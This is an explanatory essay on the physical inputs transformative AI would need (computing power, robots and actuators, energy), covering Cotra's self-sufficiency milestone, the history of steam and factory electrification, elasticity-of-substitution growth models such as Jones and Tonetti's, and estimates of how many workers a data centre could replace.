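# What transformative AI needs besides intelligence: computing power, sensors, actuators and reliable energy

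## What AI needs besides intelligence

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society or economic growth about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, proposed this definition in 2016. Other writers have used the term for much smaller changes. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI*, compared four published definitions and suggested two labels: "transformative AI" for change on the scale of electricity or the internal combustion engine, and "radically transformative AI" for change on the scale of the two revolutions. Forecasters have mostly kept the shorter name for the larger change, which raises the question of what physical means AI would need. A program that drafts contracts can alter the legal profession with little more than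 an internet connection. To multiply the output of a whole economy, AI systems would also have to work in mines, chip factories, farms and laboratories, where plans have to be carried out physically.

An auxiliary technology is a technology, besides the AI itself, that the AI needs to do a given kind of work. A chess program needs only a computer and electricity, while an AI running a mine also needs equipment such as drills, trucks, cameras and radio links, and a great deal of power. Today people do most of the work that AI lacks the equipment to do, such as reading gauges, turning wrenches and carrying parts. Full automation means production or research that needs no human labour, mental or physical, so machines would have to do these tasks too.

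### Replacing a bearing

Suppose a ball bearing that supports the shaft of a power station's cooling-water pump is wearing out, and an AI system has to replace it without human help.

To replace a worn pump bearing, an AI first needs sensors to detect the fault. An accelerometer on the pump's housing picks up vibration at the frequencies that a pitted bearing produces, and a thermometer shows that the housing is running warm. If the pump lacks these instruments, a machine has to go and listen to it. The AI then has to interpret the readings, since a misaligned shaft or a loose bolt can produce similar ones. It also has to decide when to stop the pump, whether a standby pump can carry the load, and whether a spare bearing of the right size is in stock. For the physical work, it needs actuators, which are devices that turn energy into controlled motion or force, such as a motor with its gears.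 It must close the valves, lock out the motor, drain the casing, separate the coupling and pull the old bearing off the shaft. Then it must heat the new bearing to roughly 100 °C so that the metal expands, slide it into place before it cools, and align the pump and motor shafts to within a few hundredths of a millimetre.

Each small step also involves repeated sensing, deciding and acting. To free a seized bolt, a fitter feels whether it gives, judges whether more force will turn it or shear it, pushes, and feels again. A robot that gets this feedback late or in too little detail will break bolts, however well it understands pumps.

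Each step uses power. The accelerometer needs very little, the robot far more, and the chips that do the reasoning, perhaps in a data centre hundreds of kilometres away, need more still. In this example the pump is part of the plant that supplies the power, so a failed repair can eventually stop the machines meant to carry it out. Making and delivering the spare bearing also requires a steelworks, a grinding machine and a lorry, all of which have bearings of their own.

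A more intelligent system could shorten parts of the job, perhaps by detecting the wear earlier from poorer data or by designing a simpler tool. A person or machine would still have to pull the bearing off the shaft.

### Existence, quality and number

Calling a robot hand a "precondition" for automated maintenance can mean that nobody has yet built a hand able to do the work. It can also mean that such hands exist but fail too often or cost more than a fitter's wages, or that they work and pay for themselves but the world has thousands and needs millions. People misunderstand each other because these problems have such different remedies. A missing technology needs an invention, which may come suddenly. An unreliable or expensive one needs engineering and experience in use, and a shortage requires factories, materials and time. One filmed demonstration of a robot changing a bearing would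 settle whether the technology exists but provide almost no evidence about cost or number.

Production and research also need different equipment. A factory repeats the same operations millions of times, so it needs cheap, durable machines in bulk. A laboratory may need only one of each instrument, but it needs many kinds, some of them as precise as anyone can build. Needs also vary between research fields. An AI system could do most of the work of improving algorithms with computers alone, while a new drug has to be tested in real cells and eventually in real patients. A company might therefore automate its software research completely and still depend on people to make every chip it uses.

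Any AI needs computing power and energy, but robots become strictly necessary only when there are no human helpers. People willing to work under an AI's direction can see and handle things for it, but they cannot supply its electricity or do its computing. A fit labourer sustains about 100 watts of mechanical power through a working day, which is less than a single modern AI chip draws.

### Self-sufficient AI

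One proposed milestone removes the helpers altogether. Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, supposes that every human being drops dead and asks whether the AI systems left behind could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely. If they could, she calls them self-sufficient. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and published the essay in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. She thinks the milestone more likely than not within ten years; Timothy B. Lee, who debates her in Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, thinks it might never come.)

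Her definition covers hardware as well as software: the chips, the industry that makes and powers them, and the robots that build and maintain that industry. Just to keep running, the AIs would have to repair and eventually replace power lines, buildings and generators. Making more copies might at first require only better software, such as smaller models that let more copies run on the same chips. Once software improvements ran out, machines would have to mine high-purity quartz, make silicon wafers from it, etch the wafers into chips, and build more data centers and power stations. Longer-term growth would require finding new materials as old ones ran short and guarding against rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

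AI systems could therefore have every skill on this list and still not be self-sufficient. Cotra gives the example of people continuing to maintain power plants by hand, out of habit or caution. If people then vanished, the AIs might struggle to build robots quickly enough to save the grid. She accepts that her milestone depends on deployment in this way, because she expects companies to automate the whole chain of AI production as soon as they can.

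In a further essay in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra grades the road to that point with a thought experiment that applies to any sector. Let *Y* be the sector's output with people and machines both at work, *A* its output if all the people were removed, and *H* its output if all the machines were removed. The sector reaches

- adequacy when *A* first rises above zero, so that machines alone produce something, however little;
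- parity when *A* overtakes *H*, so that losing the machines would cost more than losing the people;
- supremacy when *A* exceeds *Y*, so that output would go up if the people left.

Cotra guesses that farm yields would fall by well over 90 percent if farmers had to give up their machines, so *H* is less than a tenth of *Y*. Yet *A* is zero, since tractors and harvesters would stand idle without people. The two losses add up to far more than 100 percent because people and machines make each other more productive. Most economists take full automation to mean something near *A* = *Y*. A sector that lost 95 percent of its output when the people left would not qualify, even though adequacy literally satisfies "needs no human labour". In an earlier set of predictions, Cotra counted AI research as fully automated if the leading company could dismiss its entire technical staff and slow down by less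 than 25 percent.

She applies the three grades to two sectors, AI research and AI production, which gives six milestones. AI production covers everything that goes into building and running AI, including chips, chip factories, the makers of factory equipment and power plants. She expects research to lead. In her account, once AIs match the human contribution to research, they improve quickly and learn new skills, including physical ones, from far less data than current systems need. Production then depends mainly on putting AI in enough places and manufacturing enough actuators.

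If that is right, nearly all the remaining difficulty is in having enough actuators. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra doubts that physical bottlenecks, regulation or cultural drag would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the capabilities exist. Most of her reasons concern willingness to adopt: the industry is lightly regulated, its firms like new technology, and an AI company that finds a supplier too slow can take over the work itself. These are good reasons to expect orders for actuators, but they don't establish how fast anyone can fill them. She also argues that earlier AI systems will have automated much of the supply chain before the decisive ones arrive. That reason does concern supply, but its strength depends on how many machines are in place by then.

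### Watt's cylinder and the factory motor

In 1769 James Watt patented a steam engine that condensed its steam in a separate vessel, so that the main cylinder could stay hot and waste less fuel. The older Newcomen engines had sealed the gap around the piston with a layer of water, so they could work with a badly shaped cylinder. Watt could not use water because it would have cooled the cylinder, so he needed a rounder cylinder than workshops could then make. According to the website History of Information, he tried for several years to get one and had to make do with hammered iron, which was out of round and let steam escape past the piston. He tried adding powdered black lead to thicken the tallow that greased the piston, but the powder wore the cylinder away.

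The solution came from gun-making. The ironmaster John Wilkinson patented a method of boring cannon in 1774 and built a mill for engine cylinders at his Bersham foundry around 1775. Earlier boring machines held the cutting tool at only one end, so it could wander. Wilkinson ran a stiff bar through the full length of the cylinder and supported it at both ends. Watt could then promise the engineer John Smeaton a cylinder 72 inches across that strayed from true by no more than the thickness of a thin sixpence. The Science Museum Group's catalogue entry for the surviving bar, *Cast iron boring bar and boring head*, states that the engine's success "depended entirely" on a steam-tight fit between piston and cylinder. Watt had lacked boring of sufficient quality, and one good mill was enough to put his engine on the market.

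The electric motor worked early on, so factory electrification was slow for other reasons. According to Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, Edison's lamp dates from 1879, central power stations followed within two or three years, and a motor first drove factory machinery probably in 1883. David (1990), in "The Dynamo and the Computer", found that in 1899 electric light had reached only 3 percent of American homes, and electric motors made up less than 5 percent of the capacity for driving factory machines. Both measures took roughly two more decades to reach half. Devine puts the motors' share at 25 percent in 1909 and about 78 percent in 1929. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, put it at just over 50 percent in 1919, some 36 years after the first factory motor.

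The layout of the factories explains much of the delay. In a steam-powered plant, one engine turned iron shafts that ran along the ceiling of every floor. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines, which had to stand in rows beneath the shafts. The first electric plants kept this layout and only replaced the engine with a motor, so the gain was small. Even the next arrangement, in which each motor drove a group of machines from a shorter shaft, typically saved only 20 to 25 percent of the coal. Devine reports that fuel or purchased power made up between half a percent and 3 percent of the cost of a product, so the saving was worth less than 1 percent of total cost. According to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*, many owners who considered electricity before about 1910 chose steam again.

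The large gains came when every machine had its own motor and the shafts disappeared. Factories could then arrange machines in the order of the work and run cranes overhead, and a breakdown no longer stopped a whole room. Devine cites a summary of manufacturers' reports from 1901 in which output often rose by 20 or 30 percent with the same floor space, machines and workers. But individual drive could require five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, and it paid best in a building designed for it. David and Wright say adoption was slow largely because the old plants still worked, so replacing them was unprofitable. Power from utilities became much cheaper only after 1914 to 1917, and the favourable investment climate of the 1920s led firms to put up new buildings. Between 1919 and 1929 American manufacturing output grew more than 5 percent a year faster than its inputs of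 capital and labour, after about three decades at under 1 percent. David and Wright partly credit the labour market, where mass immigration from Europe had stopped and real hourly wages were 50 to 70 percent higher than a decade before.

Economists call inventions of this kind general-purpose technologies. David and Wright, drawing on Lipsey, Bekar and Carlaw, define them as technologies with wide scope for improvement, many uses, a place in many products and processes, and strong complementarities with existing or future technologies. These complementarities cause the delays. *Deep learning, deep change?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2018) tests whether deep learning qualifies and describes a coordination problem. Because nobody can predict how a fast-changing technology will develop, firms that might adopt it and firms that might supply its complements each have reason to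 wait for the other.

The wait for a new technology to contribute to growth is not fixed, though. *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (Crafts, 2001) compared the growth contributions of steam in Britain, and of electricity and information technology in the United States. It concluded that information technology was already contributing a relatively large amount before 1995, when many observers still saw little effect from computers.

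### AI as a builder of its own complements

An AI system might do work like redesigning a factory floor or finding a way to bore a cylinder, which dynamos and steam engines could not do. This is the main reason to doubt that their histories apply to AI. Klinger and colleagues repeat a description of deep learning as an "invention in the methods of invention", a tool that could speed up the search for other tools. In *The Platform*, an essay from his newsletter AI Prospects, the engineer Eric Drexler divides the path from goal to working system into design, development, production, deployment and adaptation, and argues that sufficiently advanced AI could speed up every stage. He adds that this does not depend on general-purpose robots, because AI could design specialised machines, which are faster and cheaper at a single task. His example is an assembly machine that makes more than 300 million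 units of one product a year and can make nothing else.

The electrical case gives a rough idea of how much time this could save. By 1904, Devine writes, most observers believed that individual motors would eventually drive nearly all large tools. The first two decades after 1883 were thus spent partly on working out what motors were good for, and a system that could design and simulate thousands of factory layouts might have cut that period to very little. Electric drive of any kind still took another fifteen years to reach half of capacity. Much of that further delay depended on cheap power, capital and the remaining life of old buildings. Better design helps less with those, although a good enough redesign can make it worthwhile to scrap a serviceable plant sooner.

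Robots shaped like people could be introduced quickly, without redesigning workplaces, because they would fit into buildings and use tools made for people. Much of the possible gain would still have to wait for later rebuilding, as it did when factories first used electric motors to turn their old line shafts.

Technologies have helped make their own complements before. In 1776, one of the first two steam engines that James Watt's firm put to work began blowing air into a blast furnace owned by John Wilkinson, who bored the firm's cylinders. The engine supplied power, while people supplied the designs and most of the labour. AI could supply the designs and, with enough actuators, the labour too, but the first of those actuators will have to come from factories that people built and still largely run.

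## How a scarce input limits output

An economy that gains plenty of computing power but still has few robots will produce more than it did before, though perhaps not much more. The gain depends on how easily computing power can substitute for robots, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. They call an input a bottleneck if its scarcity limits total output even when other inputs are plentiful.

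### The production function

A production function turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. The usual one for this problem is the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function. For two inputs it is

Y = [a·Mʳ + (1 − a)·Sʳ]^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

*Y* is output, *M* is the amount of work that machines do in the automated tasks, and *S* is the amount that people do in the remaining, scarce ones. The weight *a*, between 0 and 1, sets how much the automated tasks count. The elasticity σ (sigma) is the percentage by which producers reduce their use of *S* per unit of *M* when *S* becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to *M*. When σ is 0, they need the two in fixed proportions, like bearings and shafts, and a surplus of either is useless. When σ is between 0 and 1, some substitution is possible, but the scarce input still limits output.

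Suppose σ is 0.5 and the automated tasks have a weight of 95 percent. Then *r* is −1, and if every quantity starts at 1, the function becomes

Y = 1 / (0.95/M + 0.05/S)

If machine work grows tenfold while *S* stays at 1, the sum in brackets falls to 0.145 and output rises about 6.9-fold. A hundredfold increase in machine work raises output 16.8-fold. Output cannot rise more than 20-fold however large *M* gets, because the term 0.05/*S* stays at 0.05. After the hundredfold increase, doubling machine work again would raise output by only 9 percent, while doubling the scarce work would raise it by over 70 percent.

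Spending also shifts toward the unautomated task, which starts at 5 percent of total cost and reaches 34 percent when *M* is 10 and 84 percent when *M* is 100. The economist William Baumol described this pattern in the 1960s, and it explains why televisions have become cheap while teaching and nursing have not. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* gives the example of an economy that produces only essays and buildings. If AI makes writing a hundred times faster but does not speed up construction, the economy may only double in size. The CES function gives almost exactly that result with equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5.

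The ceiling is extremely sensitive to σ. With the same 95 and 5 percent weights:

| Elasticity σ | Output if machine work grows tenfold | Ceiling on output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.5-fold | 3.6-fold |
| 0.5 | 6.9-fold | 20-fold |
| 0.75 | 8.5-fold | 8,000-fold |
| 1 | 8.9-fold | none |

Whether σ is 0.5 or 1 matters fairly little for a tenfold expansion, but more than almost anything else for a ten-thousandfold one. People who agree about the next few years can therefore disagree sharply about the long run.

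### Weak links in the American economy

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to put real numbers into such a function. Jones and Tonetti call the hard-to-automate tasks "weak links", after the saying that a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. In their model, production consists of many tasks, and firms use either people or machines for each, whichever is cheaper. As machines improve, firms switch more tasks to them. At the moment of switching, people and machines cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. Productivity rises afterwards because machines improve at the task faster than people do.

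They fitted the model to official American accounts for private business from 1950 to 2023, for agriculture, and for four industries (computers, motor vehicles, retail and software) from 1987 to 2017. No statistical office records what share of tasks machines do, so they had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list the essential tasks in each sector and estimate how far each was automated in each decade. By these estimates, machines did about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. On average, machines replaced people in 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year.

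To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti added a feedback loop: output pays for research, research improves machines, better machines take over more tasks, and output rises again. Growth therefore speeds up, but slowly. In their January 2026 draft, output per person was only 4 percent higher by 2040, and 19 percent higher by 2060, than it would have been at a constant growth rate. (Income still grows a great deal in this scenario. At 2 percent a year it more than doubles in forty years, and the 19 percent comes on top.)

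That draft was labeled very preliminary, and the figures have since changed. In the March version, Jones and Tonetti lowered the elasticity from 0.5 to 0.3, and the gain by 2060 fell to 13 percent. Jones's slides for a talk in May, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), show gains of 4, 15 and 38 percent at three points along the curve, compared with 3, 13 and 35 percent in the March version.

The March version also has a second, much faster case, in which machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth then exceeds 6 percent a year by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. A model is no longer valid once it predicts infinite income, but the date shows how strongly growth accelerates. The authors regard the two cases as extremes and expect something in between, though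 people often quote only the slow case.

Jones and Tonetti's evidence for a low elasticity is fairly good. Most studies of how easily capital replaces labour find values below one, and they cite a survey of these studies with a mean estimate of 0.3. They argue that the figure for tasks should be no higher, since the estimates also include the effect of tasks moving from people to machines. They also point out that the share of American business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3 percent, even though a chip today has 50 million times as many transistors as one in the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms should have spent a growing share of income on it as it got cheaper.

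The automation rate is much less certain. It is ChatGPT's estimate, and the January draft called this reliance on ChatGPT the main weakness in its results. In the March version, machines in private business improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. If the true automation rate is half of ChatGPT's estimate, that lower bound drops to 0.1 percentage points. In the model, a lower automation rate also makes the future acceleration even weaker.

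The model also shows how much output would rise if one part of the economy were automated perfectly and nothing else changed. Software is about 2 percent of American output, so making it infinitely productive would add about 2 percent to output at an elasticity of 0.5, and less at 0.3. Doing the same for all cognitive work, which Jones and Tonetti put at a third of the economy, would raise output by less than a fifth at an elasticity of 0.3 but would more than triple it at 0.75. Jones concludes that growth speeds up substantially only once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a post on the economics blog Conversable Economist, accepts this argument even if AI itself keeps improving very rapidly.

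### Workers who move to the last task

The worked example assumes that the amount of human work in the last task never changes. Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), objects to this assumption in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He points out that if people must still do one task in 20, the workers whom machines have replaced in the other 19 can move to the remaining one, so production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. He expects that by then someone will probably have found a way to automate the last task too.

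The arithmetic in the first half of this argument is right. If all the displaced workers are as good at the last task as the people already doing it, *S* rises from 1 to 20, and the ceiling in the example rises from 20 to 400. But this holds only if "one task in 20" means one in 20 of the tasks that people do now. By Jones and Tonetti's count, people do only 19 percent of all tasks today, so if 5 percent of *all* tasks resist automation, the number of workers available for each can rise less than fourfold. The need for retraining would lower this further, since few displaced accountants could learn to rewire a house within a month. Freed workers also don't help when the missing input is chips or electricity rather than labour.

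Reallocation alone cannot explain the disagreement, however, because the Jones–Tonetti model already includes it. When machines take over a task in that model, the workers move to the remaining tasks and raise output there. The two sides differ mainly in their other assumptions.

The speed at which the last tasks are automated matters most. At the historical rate of 1.7 percent a year, people's share of tasks would take almost 80 years to fall from 19 to 5 percent. At the computer industry's rate of about 4 percent, it would take 33. The rate increases over time in the model, so its own dates are earlier. Binder's argument depends on a much faster decline. Growing 20-fold takes 4.3 doublings, and he expects a fully automated economy to double roughly every year, so the freed workers would sustain that growth for less than five years. He would answer that an enormous number of AI researchers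 could be working on the problem by then. That seems plausible for tasks that could be automated with a better robot hand, but it is much less convincing for work that laws or customers reserve for people.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post written after a talk by Jones, attributes almost the whole dispute to this assumption. Bayesian Investor expects robots to match a typical person at general labour around 2030, whereas Jones's slow case implies the 2040s or later. He expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, compared with 13 percent in the latest version of Jones's fast case. He also notes, fairly, that the historical data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from modern AI. His evidence for the robot forecast is weaker, because he extrapolates from METR's measurements of the length of computer tasks that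 AI systems can complete and simply asserts that the pattern carries over to physical work.

The two sides also measure different things. Jones and Tonetti want to explain the whole economy, and their examples of tasks that are hard to automate include calming a patient with dementia through a confused night, running a kindergarten class and playing professional sport. Only one of their examples, rewiring a renovated building, is clearly part of making physical goods. Binder counts only physical output, and says its growth rate doesn't depend on whether AI can replace doctors, lawyers or babysitters. Both could be right, because factory output might double every year or two while most household spending went to services that people still provide. Conventional GDP would then grow much more slowly than factory output.

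Investment is a fixed 20 percent of output in the Jones–Tonetti simulation. Binder thinks that a fully automated economy would reinvest far more, because extra machines would no longer need workers to run them. The investment rate would matter a great deal after full automation, but it matters less before then. In the worked example, once machine work has grown a hundredfold, doubling it again adds only 9 percent.

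Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, makes two further criticisms of the model. The first is that research in the model produces general ideas that improve machines at every task, whereas firms would aim their research at the bottleneck, where the profits are. But firms have had that incentive since 1950, so the historical automation rate already reflects it. The second criticism seems stronger, and leads Coey to suggest adding "digital workers", a form of labour whose numbers grow with investment. If such workers can do the bottleneck tasks, the scarce input is no longer a slowly growing human population, though physical tasks would again require robots. Coey admits that proposing such extensions is far easier than building models with them.

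### Turning a shortage into years

If people or machines can manufacture the scarce input, the useful question is how long it takes to make enough. Let *N*₀ be the quantity available now and *T* the time in which it doubles. After *t* years the quantity is *N*₀ · 2^(t/T). Setting this equal to the quantity needed, *N*, and solving for *t* gives

delay = T · log₂(N / N₀)

The base-2 logarithm of a shortage gives the number of times supply must double to close it. A thousandfold shortage takes about ten doublings, so the delay is twenty years if supply doubles every two years and ten if it doubles every year. Overestimating the quantity needed by a factor of two adds only one doubling time to the estimated delay, but getting the doubling time wrong by a factor of two makes the entire delay wrong by the same factor. Most of the effort should therefore go into estimating growth rates.

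Shortages of several inputs usually overlap. If it takes ten years to make enough chips and fifteen to make enough robots, the total wait is fifteen years, unless robot production can't start until the chips are ready. The formula also assumes a steady doubling time, which won't hold if the factories making one input run short of another.

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) combines Moravec's paradox with a growth model by the economist Pascual Restrepo. The paradox is that movement and perception, which people find easy, are harder for machines than reasoning. The usual explanation is that evolution refined movement and perception over millions of years. In Restrepo's model, AI can do any human job given enough computing power (compute). Wages can fall to the cost of the compute that could replace a worker, and labour's share of income shrinks towards zero. Bara changes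 the model so that physical work requires much more compute than cognitive work.

His example counts compute in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Replacing an hour of cognitive work takes 10¹⁴ FLOP, and replacing an hour of physical work takes 10²¹. The economy has a billion working hours a year, so full automation requires 10²³ FLOP a year for cognitive work and 10³⁰ for physical work. Supply starts at 10²² FLOP a year and grows by about 22 percent annually, doubling about every 3.47 years. Machines can then do all the cognitive work after 11.5 years and all the physical work after 92. The delay formula gives the same results. For physical work, supply must grow a hundred-millionfold, which takes 26.6 doublings, or 92 years.

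The assumed growth rate looks much too low. The 50-million-fold rise in transistors per chip that Jones and Tonetti mention took about fifty years. That is 25.6 doublings, or growth of roughly 40 percent a year. Total computing power must have grown faster, because the number of chips also rose. If computing power doubled every two years, Bara's 92 years would become 53, and if it doubled every year, they would become 27.

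The example has a more serious problem with units. Bara's introduction gives the world's AI computing capacity as about 10²² operations per *second*, but the example uses 10²² per *year*. The second figure is too low for the whole world, since one modern AI chip running at around 10¹⁵ operations a second can do about three times that many in a year. Correcting this reduces the shortage for physical work from a hundred-millionfold to about threefold. But a billion working hours is the labour of only half a million people. With three billion workers, which is closer to the world's workforce, the shortage is about 19,000-fold.

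| Shortage of compute for physical work | Compute doubles every 3.5 years | Every 2 years | Every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published (10⁸-fold) | 92 years | 53 years | 27 years |
| Units corrected (3.2-fold) | 6 years | 3 years | 2 years |
| Units corrected, 3 billion workers (19,000-fold) | 49 years | 28 years | 14 years |

These figures are not forecasts. Bara cites a range of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ operations a second for dexterous robotics, and that thousandfold uncertainty amounts to another ten doublings. With the corrected units, the world's compute passed the threshold for cognitive work long ago and is about 500 times above it, even with three billion workers. Yet people still do a great deal of cognitive work, so the quantity of compute can't be the main limit on automating it. For physical work, the model leaves out actuators. Robots need hands however much compute they have, and the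 same formula applies to the number of robots.

### When a shortage delays growth and when it caps it

With an elasticity below one, output eventually grows at the rate of its slowest-growing essential input. In the example with σ = 0.5, if machine work doubles every year and the scarce work doubles every two years, output after ten years is about 400 times its starting level and then doubles roughly every two years. If the scarce work instead stays fixed, output after ten years is 19.6 times its starting level and has almost stopped growing.

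A shortage delays growth rather than stopping it if the supply of the scarce input can keep expanding, or if something else can eventually replace it. The supply of chips, robots and power stations can keep expanding, at least until materials or sites run out. Bayesian Investor says that the elasticity of substitution stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. This goes a little too far, since an energy shortage would limit output just as much while it lasted if the elasticity were low. But people can build more power stations much faster than they can raise more workers.

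A scarce input caps output if it is essential, its quantity is fixed, and the elasticity of substitution between it and other inputs is below one. In Bara's model, some physical tasks may be impossible to automate at any price, in which case labour keeps a permanent share of income. Output can still grow without limit because Bara uses an elasticity of exactly one. With a 50 percent weight on physical work and a fixed workforce, output grows half as fast as compute. With an elasticity of 0.5, the same tasks would cap output.

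A scarce input may hold output to very slow growth rather than to a fixed level. Jones and Tonetti simulate a future in which 3 percent of tasks are never automated. Growth accelerates for decades, then falls back towards the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks, an assumed 0.5 percent a year. At that rate income takes about 140 years to double. If machines eventually take over every task, growth explodes. In an intermediate case, some task always needs people, but the share of such tasks shrinks towards zero. Growth then climbs slowly towards 19 percent a year if research feeds back into automation as strongly as it has in private business since 1950, and explodes if the feedback is as strong as in the computer industry.

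With the private-business figures, these three futures look nearly identical for the next 75 years, so several decades of modest acceleration would provide almost no evidence about whether the remaining bottlenecks were temporary or permanent. Finding that out requires examining what limits the supply of each input.

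## Computing power

The chips that train a language model can also forecast the weather, simulate a protein or plan routes for a thousand lorries, because only the program has to change. Most other capital goods do one job or a few, so idle looms can't make up for a shortage of excavators. Owners of chips can move them to whichever task needs them most without building anything new, so the total amount of computing power matters far more than how many chips each industry has.

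Large transfers of computing power do happen. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, describes how the AI company Anthropic agreed to rent an entire data centre, Colossus 1, from its competitor xAI. Colossus 1 has as much computing power as about 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips, the unit Epoch uses. xAI had used it for its own models, and Anthropic can run different ones on the same hardware.

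AI skills spread easily. Once a developer has trained a model to audit accounts, every suitable chip can run it within days, whereas a country that wants twice as many auditors has to wait years for them to qualify. However, programs written for Nvidia's chips need adapting before they run well on Google's or Amazon's.

### Training, running and controlling robots

Training a model takes far more compute than using it once. Carlsmith, whose work on the brain comes up below, gives the example of an image classifier that needed about 10¹⁹ operations to train and 10¹⁰ to classify a picture, a billion times fewer. But developers only need to train a model once, and they can then run any number of copies. When training ends, the chips used for it are free to run the model.

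Companies divide their chips between these uses. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimates that in 2025 about 44 percent of OpenAI's compute went to running models and the rest to training and experiments. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of very rapid AI progress, projects that at the end of 2027 a leading company will use 6 percent of its compute to run about a million AI researchers, each thinking at 50 times human speed, and 35 percent for their experiments.

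Robots need some of their compute on board because signals take time to travel. Light covers about 200 kilometres of optical fibre in a millisecond, so a reply from a data centre 1,000 kilometres away takes at least 10 milliseconds. Radio links, routers and the model itself usually add tens of milliseconds more. A walking robot corrects its balance hundreds of times a second, and a robot hand that detects a bolt starting to shear has to ease off almost at once. A data centre can still handle choices such as which bolt to loosen next, where half a second's delay does no harm. Robots also need onboard compute in places where there may be no reliable link, such as deep in a mine.

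Batteries limit how much computing hardware a robot can carry. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and at full power it alone would drain a typical humanoid robot's battery of about 2 kilowatt-hours in under three hours. Nvidia's Jetson Thor, a computer for robots, performs roughly 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second on at most 130 watts. However, its memory delivers data at less than a tenth of the H100's speed, which limits the size of the models it can run quickly. Binder's growth model avoids the problem by putting every robot's AI in a data centre. That seems a fair simplification for estimating costs, but real robots will need some extra hardware for reflexes.

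### How many workers a data centre could replace

Estimates of the computing power that transformative AI needs usually start from the human brain. For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods of estimation. The method he relies on most counts the signals that cross the junctions between nerve cells. There are between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ of these each second, and a computer might need 1 to 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each, which gives a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Another method suggests an upper bound, based on the brain's energy use and the physical minimum of energy that computing requires.

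Carlsmith concludes that, given the right software, 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, and that there is less than a 10 percent chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. He offers these numbers tentatively, since neuroscientists do not agree on how the brain computes. He also warns that a computer that performs enough FLOP per second could still fail because it has too little memory or moves data too slowly.

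Binder applies the central figure to a server with eight H100s. It performs about 30 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, draws about 12 kilowatts and costs about $425,000 with its share of the building, cooling and power supply. It could therefore do the work of 30 brains at a time. It can also run for all 8,760 hours of the year, while an employee works about 2,000. If *C* is the FLOP per second needed to match a brain,

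workers per server = (30 × 10¹⁵ / C) × (8,760 / 2,000)

With *C* at 10¹⁵, one server could replace about 130 workers. One gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, can power about 83,000 such servers, enough to replace 11 million workers. The servers and buildings would cost about $35 billion.

| FLOP per second to match a brain | Workers per server | Workers per gigawatt | Capital cost per worker |
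|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 13,000 | 1.1 billion | $32 |
| 10¹⁵ | 130 | 11 million | $3,200 |
| 10¹⁷ | 1.3 | 110,000 | $320,000 |

At 10²¹, a full gigawatt would replace 11 people.

The server's stated speed is somewhat too high. Nvidia's peak figure includes multiplications by zero that the chip can skip, and leaving them out cuts the figure by about half. Real programs reach only part of this lower peak.

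The brain may also be a poor guide to what AI needs, so the estimate should be checked against AI systems that already do useful work. Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. To estimate the number of digital workers, Epoch AI calculated that OpenAI's GPT-5 generated about 19 trillion tokens a day on hardware equal to some 480,000 H100s. People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, which would make GPT-5's output equal to that of 80 million people. But GPT-5 uses more tokens than a person does for the same work. On METR's software test tasks, it needed 100,000 to 1 million tokens for work that takes a person an hour, which implies only 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch's combined estimate is 7 million workers, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

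Spread over 60,000 eight-chip servers, 7 million workers comes to 117 per server, remarkably close to Binder's 130. Part of this is luck. Binder uses peak speeds, while Epoch assumes that the chips achieve only 5 to 30 percent of theirs, and GPT-5 makes up the difference by using far fewer operations for a day's work than a brain would at 10¹⁵ a second. (Using brain estimates instead, Epoch gets only about 100,000 workers from the same hardware. It calls this 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but the two numbers differ by a factor of 70.)

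Running a large AI model depends heavily on memory. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) modelled racks of 72 newer Nvidia chips running Kimi K2.6, an open model about as capable as GPT-5. At each step of generating text, the chips have to read the model's trillion parameters, which take up 500 gigabytes, from memory. One reading can serve hundreds of users at once, so each user's share of the work is small. Long inputs take more work because the rack has to process the whole input before it writes anything, then read its stored record of that input again for every new token. Epoch compared its estimates with real test runs and found that the chips reached about 65 percent of their peak arithmetic speed but only 30 percent of their peak memory speed.

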